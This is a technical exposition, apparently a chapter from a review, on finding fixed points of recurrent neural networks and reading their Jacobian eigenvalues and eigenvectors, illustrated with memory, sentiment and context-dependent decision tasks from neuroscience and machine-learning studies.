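SCYFI finds cycles in the same way. For a cycle of k steps, it picks a sequence of k regions, combines their linear updates into one and solves for a state that returns to itself after k steps. It checks the signs at every step and discards results that merely repeat a shorter cycle. In a network fitted to the membrane voltage of a cortical neuron, with about a million regions, it found an attracting cycle of 39 steps that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. Trying every sequence of 39 regions would mean about 2⁷⁸⁰ combinations. (Eisenmann and colleagues mainly used the algorithm to follow such changes during training, which a later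 section covers.)

In two-unit networks, the number of region combinations searched before finding a first cycle grew linearly with the length of the cycle, while for exhaustive search it grows exponentially. Tests on larger networks looked for one particular fixed point in each. The number of regions searched grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of units when the weights were small, and with the square of the number of units in a more typical range of weights. This range was based on 361 trained networks, more than 95 percent of which fell within it.

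These results are impressive, but they measure the time to find one object, not all of them. In the small-weight test, Eisenmann and colleagues set the search limits so that at least 50 of 75 runs found the target. That standard is reasonable for measuring speed but would be a poor one for judging whether a list is complete.

The convergence results show only that SCYFI, with enough random starts, will eventually start in every region and so find every fixed point. For a 20-unit network, exhaustive search is a faster way to be certain. Checking all the regions in order takes about a million solutions, while a 99 percent chance of starting in any particular region takes about 4.8 million random starts.

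A second theorem guarantees fast convergence, but only when the norms of L and W, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector, add up to less than 1. The weights and biases must also meet one of two sign conditions. In the first, all of them are non-negative, every candidate solution lies in the same region, and the search needs at most two iterations. In the second, the weights between units are negative or zero, and the candidates lie in a small number of regions. If that number stays small enough as networks get larger, the work grows at most linearly with network size.

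The condition on the norms means that each update brings any two states closer together, so the network has exactly one fixed point, and running the network is enough to find it. The theorem therefore does not apply to a network with several memories. It does not cover typical trained networks either, because their matrix norms mostly fall between 1 and 3.

### Low-rank networks

In some networks, the state cannot reach most of the regions. A network has rank R if its N × N weight matrix is a product J = U Vᵀ, where U and V have only R columns each. The recurrent input then pushes the state only along the R directions in U, and any other component decays to zero. Every fixed point therefore has the form x = U z, where z is a list of R numbers.

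Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, used this to count the regions that matter. In the R-dimensional space of z, each unit switches on or off across a flat boundary, which is a line if R = 2. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, so a rank-2 network of three units can show at most seven of its eight on-off patterns. In general, N boundaries make at most

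C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

regions, where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of N. For fixed R, this grows as N to the power R, not exponentially. A rank-2 network of 128 rectified units has at most 8,257 reachable regions out of a nominal 3 × 10³⁸.

To list the regions, the algorithm takes each group of R units and solves for the point where all of them sit exactly at their thresholds. Up to 2ᴿ regions meet at that point, one for each way of switching those units on or off, and the algorithm records them all. It then solves for the fixed point in each recorded region and checks the result as before. For the 128-unit network, this takes about 16,000 systems of two equations, after which the list is complete. (The basic algorithm assumes that no boundaries are parallel and no more than R meet at a point. Pals and colleagues also describe how to handle the exceptions.)

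Pals and colleagues compared this with SCYFI on a rank-2 network trained to remember an angle, which had 17 fixed points. Given the same number of matrix inversions, SCYFI generally did not find all 17. On a similar network with 128 units, it did not find them all within the time of the experiment. Pals and colleagues suspect that its random starts kept leading to the same few regions. Eisenmann and colleagues likewise observed that searches from many different regions quickly converge on the same small set of regions, and they attribute SCYFI's speed to this. The same convergence may therefore help SCYFI find a first fixed point quickly but slow its search for the remaining ones.

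The computation needed for the complete search rises steeply with rank. With 128 units, the maximum number of regions is 276 million at rank 5 and more than 10¹⁴ at rank 10. Units with more thresholds also raise the maximum. Pals and colleagues' rank-3 model of brain-wave recordings has 512 units with two thresholds each, which makes up to 178 million regions, so a complete search would be long but possible. For higher ranks, they suggest listing the reachable regions first and starting SCYFI only from those. This helped in their tests, but it no longer guarantees that every fixed point will be found.

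### Choosing a method

| Method | Suitable networks | Main cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing q | any differentiable network | one optimization per starting state | nothing about completeness |
| Directional fibers | smooth networks, tested up to 64 units | a linear system of N + 1 equations per Newton iteration, for an unknown number of steps | each step stays on the curve, under conditions on the weights |
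| Checking every region | piecewise-linear, up to about 20 or 30 units | 2ᴺ linear systems | a complete list |
| SCYFI | piecewise-linear, including larger networks | often few linear systems per point found | completeness only in the limit of many starts |
| Low-rank enumeration | piecewise-linear with very low rank | about Nᴿ small linear systems | a complete list |

A complete list of fixed points is therefore available only for rectified networks that are small or have very low rank. Most training methods don't keep the rank low, so an analyst who wants a complete list has to impose low rank during training. Truncating the weights afterwards would produce a different network with its own fixed points. Gated networks such as LSTMs are not piecewise-linear, so neither complete method applies to them. Katz and Reggia wrote in 2016 that they knew of no efficient and precise way to locate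 all the fixed points of an arbitrary network, and the later exact methods apply only to restricted architectures.

How much a missed fixed point matters depends on the claim. To show that a particular saddle controls a decision, an analyst needs only that saddle and evidence that trajectories pass close to it. Claiming that a network has no other memories, or that two networks have the same arrangement of fixed points, requires a complete list or at least an estimate of what the search could have missed. Even with a complete list, the analyst of a network with more than a thousand fixed points would still have to work out which ones are involved in the task.

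## What Jacobian eigenvalues show about stability, timescale and frequency

In a network of 1,000 units, the Jacobian at each fixed point has a million entries but only 1,000 eigenvalues, known together as its spectrum. Most of them usually belong to modes that die out within a few steps, so reading a spectrum is largely a matter of finding the few that don't. The rules for a single eigenvalue, or a complex conjugate pair, depend on whether time is continuous or discrete:

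| | Continuous time, λ = a ± ib | Discrete time, μ = r e^(±iθ) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode decays if | a < 0 | r < 1 |
| Mode grows if | a > 0 | r > 1 |
| Time constant of decay | −1/a | −1/ln r steps |
| Time for one full turn | 2π/b | 2π/θ steps |

Here r is the magnitude of μ, and θ is its complex argument, the angle in radians between μ and the positive real axis.

### Stability and the time step

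Many networks have both kinds of eigenvalue, because researchers write down a differential equation and then simulate it in Euler steps. One step of length Δt takes x to x + Δt F(x), so its Jacobian is I + Δt A. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as A, and each eigenvalue λ of A becomes

μ = 1 + Δt λ.

With Δt = 0.1, for example, λ = −1 becomes μ = 0.9.

Changing the step length leaves the fixed points where they are, but it can change their stability. If a point attracts in the simulation, it also attracts in the differential equation, because 1 + Δt λ can only have a magnitude below 1 if the real part of λ is negative. The reverse holds only for short enough steps. A mode with λ = a ± ib and a < 0 decays in the simulation only if

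Δt < −2a/(a² + b²).

This limit is small for modes that rotate quickly and decay slowly. For λ = −0.01 ± 0.5i, it is 0.08. At Δt = 0.1, |μ| is about 1.00025, so an oscillation that decays in the differential equation slowly grows in the simulation.

*Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) compares the two rules for a discrete network that replaces its whole state at every step, which corresponds to Δt = 1. Here μ = −3 corresponds to λ = −2, so the continuous network returns quickly to its fixed point, while the discrete one jumps to the opposite side at each step and lands twice as far away. An analyst should therefore use the eigenvalues of the update the network actually runs, even if a paper describes the network with a differential equation.

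### How long a mode lasts

In discrete time, a mode with a positive real eigenvalue μ shrinks from its initial size h(0) to μᵗ h(0) after t steps. Setting this equal to h(0) e^(−t/τ) gives μ = e^(−1/τ), and so

τ = −1/ln |μ|.

Because the formula uses the eigenvalue's magnitude, it also works for negative and complex eigenvalues. After τ steps, the mode has fallen to 37 percent of its initial size. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives a time constant of 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. For magnitudes this close to 1, τ is nearly 1/(1 − |μ|).

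In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this formula to estimate how much of a text a network could remember. One of their networks was an LSTM that read Yelp reviews word by word and classified them as positive or negative. At its fixed points, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two around 100. Over an average review of about 175 words, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 keeps 84 percent of its size and one with a time constant of 100 keeps 17 percent, so only a few modes could carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

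Long time constants are sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalue. If the true value is 0.999, an estimate that is off by up to 0.0005 gives a time constant between about 670 and 2,000 steps. An error of the same size can also make an attractor look like a saddle, by moving the estimated eigenvalue from 0.9998 to 1.0003. This would hardly matter on a 175-word review, over which a mode shrinks by 3 percent with the first eigenvalue and grows by 5 percent with the second. When a mode is much slower than the task, its time constant is more informative than the label "stable" or "unstable".

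The estimated time constant of 1,000 steps also depends on the linear approximation staying accurate for that long. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the LSTM's next state with the one predicted by the linear system at the nearest fixed point and found an error of around 10 percent in a single step, while the slowest mode decays by only 0.1 percent per step. Much of the error may lie in other directions, but over many steps the linear trajectories drifted away from the real ones. The estimate is good evidence that the LSTM has a mode much slower than the rest, but weaker evidence that the real network loses information at exactly that rate.

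Some studies summarize a spectrum by its largest eigenvalue magnitude. Abulikemu and colleagues averaged this maximum over the 100 slowest points of each network, and then over task variants and random seeds. An average that mixes maxima above and below 1 is hard to interpret, because a lower maximum means faster forgetting when it is below 1 but slower departure from the point when it is above 1. Reporting how many points have a maximum on each side of 1 would avoid this problem.

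### Frequency

In discrete time, a complex pair of eigenvalues rotates the state by an angle θ at each step. For μ = 0.95 ± 0.2i, the magnitude is 0.971 and the angle is 0.208 radians, so a displacement completes one rotation in about 30 steps and shrinks to 41 percent of its original size in that time. A negative real eigenvalue has θ = π, so the state alternates between two sides of the fixed point, as Wiles and Elman described in their one-unit network.

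If the magnitude is above 1, the displacement spirals outwards. In a linear system it would grow forever, but in a network the units saturate and the growth often ends in a steady oscillation. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) tracked this change as networks learned a periodic task on strings of symbols. Early in training, each input symbol had one attracting fixed point. As training continued, the largest eigenvalue magnitude rose and disturbances took longer to die away. Once the magnitude passed 1, holding the input constant produced a sustained oscillation around the fixed point.

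### Counting the repelling directions

When a saddle has one positive eigenvalue λ, the state's displacement from the saddle grows along the corresponding eigenvector v as c₀ e^(λt), where c₀ is the initial component along v, while the other N − 1 components shrink. Whatever those other components were, the state leaves close to the line through the saddle along v, in one direction if c₀ is positive and in the opposite direction if c₀ is negative. A saddle can therefore collect trajectories from a large volume and send them to either of two attractors.

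The states that approach the saddle form a surface with N − 1 dimensions. Such a surface can divide an N-dimensional space in two, as a line divides a plane, so it can be the boundary between two basins. If the saddle has two repelling directions, this surface has only N − 2 dimensions and cannot divide the space, just as a point cannot divide a plane. Trajectories can leave such a saddle in any direction within a plane, and may reach more than two attractors.

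The positive eigenvalue also determines how long a close decision takes. In the two-variable system from earlier sections, λ is 0.37 at the saddle, so a component of 0.001 along the unstable direction needs about 12.6 time units to grow to 0.1. Starting half as far from the boundary adds another 1.9 time units.

Both exits from a saddle could lead to the same attractor. To find out, the analyst starts one simulation slightly to each side of the saddle along v and runs both until they settle.

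The linear approximation describes the boundary only near the saddle. An input may push the state across somewhere else, where the boundary can have a quite different orientation. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, trained a second neural network to represent the whole boundary. They looked for a function ψ of the state that obeys dψ/dt = λψ along every trajectory, with λ a positive number chosen in advance. Near a saddle, the component c already obeys an equation of this kind, with the saddle's own eigenvalue, and it is zero on the boundary. For the one-variable system dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at ±1, the exact solution with λ = 1 is

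ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|.

The Koopman eigenfunction built from the eigenvalue at the unstable point x = 0 is zero there and grows without limit towards either attractor. Eigenfunctions built from the attractors' eigenvalues behave in the opposite way, going to infinity at the boundary between the basins in a two-attractor example from *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (2026).

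Dabholkar and Barak tested their method on a 64-unit network trained to remember one bit. They drew curves between its two attractors and simulated the network from 100 points along each curve to find where it crossed from one basin to the other. The zeros of ψ closely matched these crossings. They then used ψ to find the smallest push that would flip the bit, which was smaller than the push needed directly toward the other attractor.

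### Switching a three-bit memory

The number of repelling directions can explain the computation in the 1,000-unit network that Sussillo and Barak trained on the three-bit memory task. Training changed only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network, so its internal dynamics changed too. Each of the eight memories can change by a single bit in three ways, which gives 24 possible transitions. They kept the input at zero during the search for fixed points because the input pulses are brief and the network has to hold its memory between them.

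Of the 26 fixed points, eight were attractors, 16 were saddles with a single repelling direction, and two had four such directions. Simulated trajectories that started just to either side of each of the 16 saddles ran to the attractor on that side. Trajectories leaving the other two points appeared to connect three memories.

This arrangement suggests that the saddles control the switches, and they tested this on the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). They raised the input pulse from 0 to its normal size of 1 in small increments. With a weak pulse, the state fell back to the original memory. Stronger pulses brought the trajectory closer to the saddle, until it passed to the other side and settled at the new memory.

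There must be a critical pulse strength that separates pulses that flip the bit from pulses that don't. A pulse of exactly that strength would put the state on the boundary between the basins, where it could reach neither memory. The state could in principle end up on a cycle within the boundary instead of at a fixed point. The approach to the saddle is evidence against this and identifies which fixed point is involved, but it is direct evidence for only one of the 24 transitions. The linear approximation also predicts that halving the gap between the pulse strength and the critical strength should lengthen the settling time by ln 2/λ, where λ is the saddle's positive eigenvalue. Measuring this delay would test the eigenvalue as well as the saddle's position.

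Golub and Sussillo found much the same arrangement of fixed points in their 16-unit LSTM, whose trajectories passed around the saddles during example trials. They did not vary the pulse strength, so their result replicates the arrangement but not the test of what the saddles do. The replication is still useful because an LSTM has very different equations.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on the task. They combined four architectures with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights), and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points. The representative network they show has eight attractors, and saddles with one, two or three repelling directions. These are the types of fixed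 point expected if the memories sit at the corners of a cube.

To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each one into a graph by starting 100 simulations near every fixed point and recording how often the state ended up at each of the others. The graphs were very similar across architectures, while the shapes of the trajectories varied much more. Comparing the graphs required equal numbers of fixed points, so they discarded the networks with an unusual number, less than 10 percent of the total. This excluded some of the networks whose graphs were most likely to differ.

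Networks can perform the same task with different dynamics, so Al Mubasher and Awad overstate such findings when they say that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) began with 64-unit networks that stored the eight memories as eight attractors, then gradually changed their weights in directions chosen to have little effect on the task error. As the weights changed, a continuous surface with a separate region for each memory replaced the eight fixed points. Ordinary training may usually lead to eight attractors, but the task does not require them, because a network only has to hold each memory for as long as its trials last.

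### Generating sine waves

Fixed points help explain memories because memories sit at them, but an oscillation never comes to rest, and its trajectory may stay far from any fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce 51 sine waves, with a constant input specifying which one to produce. The frequencies were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per second (periods of 63 to 10 seconds). During training, they drove the network with the target wave at the start of each batch to set its initial state. After training, the constant input alone was enough to produce the wave.

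They held the input at its value for each frequency during the search (a later section explains why). At all 51 fixed points in the middle of the oscillations, two eigenvalues had positive real parts and the other 198 had negative ones. The two formed a complex conjugate pair, so the state spirals outwards in one plane and decays in all other directions. Their imaginary part gives the rate of rotation in radians per second, which agreed closely with the target frequency at every point.

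The linear system would spiral outwards forever, so it cannot explain why the output has an amplitude of 1. Its frequency could also have been wrong, since the trajectory runs well away from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak therefore compared the linear and quadratic terms, as described earlier, and found that the linear term was at least twice as large on every trajectory.

This check leaves out the cubic and higher terms, which can matter in such a network. Its units use the tanh function, whose curvature is zero at the origin, so the quadratic term can be small even where the cubic term is not. A simple oscillator shows what the cubic term can do. Let z be a complex number that represents the state in the plane of rotation, with

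dz/dt = (a + iω) z − (1 + ik) |z|² z.

The oscillator has no quadratic term, so it passes the check comparing linear and quadratic terms at any distance from the fixed point. The linear part gives a growth rate a and a frequency ω. The cubic part stops the growth at a radius of √a and changes the frequency to ω − ka. If a is small, the shift is small, so the eigenvalues predict the frequency well even though the cubic term sets the amplitude. Sussillo and Barak describe the oscillatory modes in their network as only slightly unstable, which fits this explanation. The agreement at 51 frequencies is stronger evidence for the linear account than the comparison of the two terms.

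Maheswaranathan and colleagues also trained their large set of networks on a similar sine-wave task, leaving out LSTMs with rectified units because they did not train well. Each input value again had a single fixed point with one mildly unstable pair of complex eigenvalues. These networks run in discrete time, so the angle θ of the eigenvalues gives the frequency. This frequency was close to the requested one, and the small errors differed systematically between architectures and activation functions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues attribute these differences to the higher-order terms, which contribute more in some types of network than in others.

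## What left and right eigenvectors show about how inputs are integrated

Eigenvalues determine how long a disturbance lasts, but not how much of it enters the slow, long-lasting mode. A network that adds up evidence over time needs a direction in which to store the total, and each input has to move the total by the right amount. At a fixed point, the right eigenvector of the slow mode is the direction in which the total is stored, and the left eigenvector determines how much each input changes it.

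A left eigenvector of the Jacobian A is a vector w that satisfies wᵀA = λwᵀ. It has the same eigenvalue as the matching right eigenvector but usually points in a different direction. If the eigenvalues are all different, w is orthogonal to every right eigenvector except the matching one, so the dot product of w with a disturbance depends only on how much of that right eigenvector the disturbance contains.

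### How far a pulse moves a stored value

Suppose a network stores a number as its position along a line attractor and then receives a brief input pulse. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) derive how much the pulse changes the stored number. They trace their argument to H. S. Seung's 1996 paper on how the brain keeps the eyes still.

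Let r be the displacement from a fixed point on the line, so that the linearized dynamics are dr/dt = M r. Any displacement is a sum of right eigenvectors,

r = e₀v₀ + e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + …,

or r = V e, where the eigenvectors are the columns of V. Solving for the amounts gives e = V⁻¹ r. The rows of V⁻¹ are the left eigenvectors, scaled so that each has a dot product of 1 with its own right eigenvector. As before, each amount then evolves independently, in proportion to e^(λⱼt).

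Every position on the line is a fixed point, so a displacement along the line's direction ρ produces no motion, and Mρ = 0. This makes ρ a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and we can call it v₀. The other eigenvalues have negative real parts, because the state returns to the line from the sides. If the pulse displaces the state by i, it contains an amount s · i of the direction ρ, where s is the matching row of V⁻¹. This row is the selection vector. The amount s · i never changes, while all the others decay, so the state ends at

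r = (s · i) ρ.

If ρ has length 1, the stored value has moved by s · i. (Here i is the pulse's effect on the state, meaning the raw input multiplied by the Jacobian with respect to the input.)

For example, take ρ = (1, 0) and s = (1, −1), which belong to the system

dr₁/dt = −r₂
dr₂/dt = −r₂.

A pulse i = (1, 0.8) puts the state at r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0.8. Then r₂ = 0.8e^(−t) and r₁ = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−t), so the state's position along the line falls from 1 to 0.2, which equals s · i = 1 − 0.8. The difference r₁ − r₂ stays at 0.2 because the dynamics only move the state at right angles to s. Measuring the position along the line just after the pulse would overestimate the pulse's lasting effect by a factor of five. A pulse of (0, −1) doesn't move the state along the line at first, but eventually moves it by 1.

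The angle between the pulse and the line does not reliably predict the effect either. Pagan and colleagues give three systems in which the same pulse has a final effect of 0.2, although the angle between the pulse and the line is about 6, 39 and 84 degrees. The only constraint linking s and ρ is s · ρ = 1, so they cannot be orthogonal, and if the angle between them is θ, the length of s is 1/cos θ.

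### Non-normal matrices and transient growth

The eigenvectors of a normal matrix are mutually orthogonal and s equals ρ, so a pulse's initial movement along the line is also its final effect. Pagan and colleagues warn against basing intuitions on this case. Symmetric matrices are normal, but there is no reason to expect a trained network to have symmetric weights unless something in the training imposes them. Even symmetric weights do not guarantee a normal Jacobian, because the slopes of the S-curve scale the columns of the weight matrix by different amounts.

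Non-normal systems can amplify a disturbance even when every mode decays. Consider

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂
dx₂/dt = −2x₂.

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2, and the right eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (10, −1), are less than 6 degrees apart. Starting from (0, 1), the first variable follows x₁ = 10(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)). It peaks at 2.5 at t ≈ 0.69 and then decays, so the disturbance grows to about two and a half times its original size.

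The left eigenvector for the slower mode is (1, 10), so the starting state (0, 1) contains 10 units of that mode. At first, the faster mode cancels all of it. Because the faster mode decays sooner, the cancellation weakens and the disturbance grows before it shrinks, which the eigenvalues alone do not show.

Nearly parallel eigenvectors also make the eigenvalues sensitive to small errors in the Jacobian. Changing the coefficient of x₁ in the second equation from 0 to 0.01 moves the slower eigenvalue from −1 to about −0.91. Changing it to 0.2 moves the eigenvalue to 0, which turns a decaying mode into a perfect memory. To a first approximation, an error in the Jacobian can move an eigenvalue by up to 1/cos θ times the error's size, where θ is again the angle between the left and right eigenvectors, so this angle is worth reporting alongside any very long time constant.

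### How single words move a sentiment network

This analysis is easiest to interpret in a network that adds up one kind of evidence. The sentiment study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, whose LSTM time constants appeared in the previous section, also covered GRUs, the simpler gated update-gate networks, and ungated "vanilla" networks. They trained each type on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

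With the input at zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, these points lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout weights, which convert the state into a positive or negative verdict. As the LSTM read a review, its state moved gradually towards one end of the curve. A later section explains why trained networks have lines of slow points instead of exact line attractors.

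The linear approximation gives the effect of each word separately. If a word x arrives k steps before the end of the review, its contribution to the final state is

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J_inp x),

where rₐ and ℓₐ are the right and left eigenvectors of mode a, and J_inp is the Jacobian with respect to the input. For the slowest mode, λ is close to 1, which in discrete time plays the role of 0 in continuous time. The word's lasting contribution is therefore about r₁ (ℓ₁ · J_inp x), wherever it appeared. This is the earlier result (s · i) ρ in different notation.

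To test this, Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words, based on the weights of a bag-of-words classifier, which scores each word separately. Across the fixed points, ℓ₁ · J_inp x was large in magnitude for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and near zero for neutral ones. The right eigenvector r₁ pointed along the curve. A word like "delicious" therefore pushes the state towards a neighbouring fixed point on the positive side, where it stays until another word moves it.

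On this account, the network mostly counts positive and negative words. The accuracy figures support this. On Yelp, a bag-of-words classifier scored 93.4 percent, almost as high as the 95.0 to 95.8 percent for the gated networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the gated networks gain a few points by also handling phrases such as "not bad", which a later section covers. On IMDB, however, the bag-of-words classifier beat all four architectures, and on the Stanford sentences the best network was only half a point ahead.

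The mechanism was similar in nearly all combinations of architecture and dataset. One exception was the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. The linear account also has a limit even where the line attractor is clear. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues classified reviews with the linearized LSTM, it was much less accurate than the original, although a linear model trained from scratch came within about 3 percent of the original. The task is therefore nearly linear, and the linearized LSTM probably lost accuracy because errors built up, as described in the previous section.

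### Selecting motion or colour by context

A sentiment network can use the same selection vector throughout, because "delicious" is always positive. In other tasks, an input should affect the response in one context but not in another. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied such a task in two macaque monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. Depending on a cue, they had to look at one of two targets to report either the main direction of motion or the more common colour.

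Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each combining the activity of several neurons, in and around the frontal eye field, a region involved in choosing eye movements. They combined the units into one population and used regression to find the directions in state space corresponding to choice, motion, colour and context. As evidence accumulated, the state moved along the choice direction, which was nearly the same in both contexts. Motion and colour pushed the state away from the choice direction, whether or not they were relevant.

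This was surprising because a common theory held that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion in the colour context moved the state further along the motion direction than moderate motion did in the motion context, but it barely affected the monkey's choice. The colour results were clear in only one monkey. In the other, the colour signal looked much like the choice signal, so Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour in that monkey.

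To find a mechanism that could produce this pattern, they trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour inputs and a constant input for context, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. With the motion and colour inputs off, each context had its own approximate line attractor, with an attractor for one of the two choices at each end.

They then started the network at the fixed points and gave it 1-millisecond pulses. In either context, both kinds of pulse initially moved the state along the line. Over the following milliseconds, the recurrent dynamics increased the movement from the relevant pulse and reversed the movement from the irrelevant one. The linearized dynamics reproduced this well. The line kept nearly the same direction in both contexts, but the selection vector changed direction so that it aligned with the relevant input and was orthogonal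 to the irrelevant one.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let ρ be (1, 0) in both contexts, and let a motion pulse be (0.5, 0.5) and a colour pulse be (0.5, −0.5). Each pulse initially moves the state by 0.5 along the line. In the motion context, let s be (1, 1), so that motion has a final effect of 1 and colour has none. In the colour context, let s be (1, −1), which swaps the two effects.

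The mechanism also works without a true line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained one variant of the network with an urgency signal that pushed it towards a decision, and the state of this network drifted along a curve of slow points. Another variant, trained only on strong evidence without internal noise, had a saddle between the two choices. In both, the left eigenvector of the slowest mode determined which input affected the choice. Near the saddle, the only change to the formula is that the effect grows with time, as (s · i) e^(λt) ρ.

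### Three ways for context to change an input's effect

The network's activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects, although the recorded motion and colour signals faded before the end of the trial and the network's did not. But a resemblance between trajectories does not establish that the monkeys' brains also turn a selection vector, because other mechanisms could produce similar trajectories. Pagan and colleagues worked out what the alternatives are. Context can change the final effect s · i by changing s, i or both. If Δ stands for the difference between contexts and a bar for the average over them, then

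Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī.

The term Δs · ī is selection-vector modulation, the mechanism in the 2013 account. The term s̄ · Δi is input modulation. They divide it into a direct part, in which the input changes along the line attractor, and an indirect part, in which it changes at right angles to the line. Continuing the two-dimensional example, here are three ways for a pulse to have an effect of 1 when it is relevant and 0 when it is not:

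| Mechanism | Relevant context | Irrelevant context | Difference along the line just after the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | i = (0.5, 0.5), s = (1, 1) | i = (−0.5, 0.5), s = (1, 1) | 1 |
| Indirect input modulation | i = (0.5, 0.5), s = (1, 1) | i = (0.5, −0.5), s = (1, 1) | 0 |
| Selection-vector modulation | i = (0.5, 0.5), s = (1, 1) | i = (0.5, 0.5), s = (1, −1) | 0 |

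The irrelevant pulse is as large as the relevant one in all three rows. A strong irrelevant signal in the prefrontal cortex is therefore evidence against early filtering, but not against input modulation. Pagan and colleagues confirmed this by engineering networks with different mixtures of the three mechanisms, all of which produced averaged trajectories qualitatively similar to those from the animals.

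To distinguish the mechanisms, they trained rats on a version of the task with discrete pulses of sound. During a 1.3-second train, each pulse came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. In one context the rat had to report which side had more pulses, and in the other whether more of them were high or low. With discrete pulses, researchers can estimate the average response to a single pulse and see how quickly the responses in the two contexts diverge along the choice direction. As the table shows, direct modulation produces a difference immediately, while the other two mechanisms take time to produce one.

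In recordings of 3,495 neurons from seven rats, some rats showed an early difference between contexts and others a gradual one. The pattern could also differ between location and pitch within the same rat. All the rats had learned the task, so equally trained animals appear to solve it in different ways.

Pagan and colleagues also predicted how context should affect behaviour. If the difference between contexts develops slowly, there is no time to amplify or cancel a pulse just before the decision, so context should matter less for late pulses than for early ones. If the difference is immediate, context should matter equally for both. Across the rats, the neural and behavioural measures were correlated in the predicted direction (r = −0.73), even though one came from pulses in the first half of the stimulus and the other from pulses in the second half. The correlation is encouraging but imprecise,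 because it is based on two measurements from each of seven rats.

The experiment can only estimate the share of direct input modulation. Separating indirect modulation from a change in the selection vector's direction would require knowing s, which nobody can measure directly in an animal. The monkey recordings are similarly ambiguous. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to the prefrontal responses and found that models in which context changed the recurrent dynamics performed as well as models in which it subtly changed the inputs.

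### Two linearizations of the same network

In an artificial network, the analyst can compute s exactly, but the split between the mechanisms still depends on the choice of coordinates. The state can be the list of activations x, which are the summed inputs to the units, or the list of firing rates r that the S-curve g produces from them. The two forms of the network equation are

τ dx/dt = −x + W g(x) + u
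τ dr/dt = −r + g(W r + u),

where τ is a time constant, W the weight matrix and u the input. Let D be a diagonal matrix containing the slope of each unit's S-curve at the fixed point. Writing x, r and u for small changes from their values there, the linearized equations are

τ dx/dt = −x + W D x + u
τ dr/dt = −r + D W r + D u.

Multiplying the activation equation by D and substituting r = D x gives the firing-rate equation, so Pagan and colleagues conclude that the two equations describe the same dynamics. The eigenvalues are also identical. The equations differ in where D appears. D depends on context because the context input moves the fixed points to different parts of the S-curves. In firing-rate coordinates, D multiplies the input, so context can change the input's effect on the state. In activation coordinates, the input enters as u in every context, so any effect of context has to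 appear in the selection vector.

Two units show the ambiguity with numbers. Let all four weights be 1, and let an input pulse of (1, 0) arrive. In context A the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, and in context B they are 0.2 and 0.8. Both contexts have a line attractor, and the analysis gives:

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations: input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Activations: selection vector | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
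| Firing rates: input | (0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| Firing rates: selection vector | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Final effect, s · i | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The slope is part of the selection vector s in activation coordinates and part of the input i in firing-rate coordinates, so only s changes in the first case and only i in the second. The final effect is the same because both calculations multiply the same weights, slopes and inputs.

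Mante and colleagues linearized their network in activation coordinates, where input modulation could not have appeared whatever the weights were. Pagan and colleagues therefore trained 1,000 new networks and analysed them in firing-rate coordinates. Most of these networks still clustered near pure selection-vector modulation, so the 2013 conclusion about trained networks largely holds. The engineered networks show that training finds only some of the possible solutions, which is a reason for caution in using trained networks as models of the brain.

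Firing-rate coordinates are better for comparisons with recordings because electrodes measure firing rates. They also allow all three mechanisms to appear. But a statement such as "80 percent selection-vector modulation" is meaningful only if the coordinates are specified. The final effect of an input does not depend on the choice of coordinates, provided that both calculations measure the stored value in the same units.

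### Networks whose rank fixes the answer

The two-unit example has a weight matrix of rank one, and its constant selection vector in firing-rate coordinates is no accident. Any rank-one matrix has the form W = αβᵀ, so

D W = (Dα) βᵀ.

The selection vector is the left eigenvector, β, which does not depend on D. Context can change the line attractor, Dα, and the effective input, D u, but it cannot change the direction of the selection vector, so such a network can only use input modulation.

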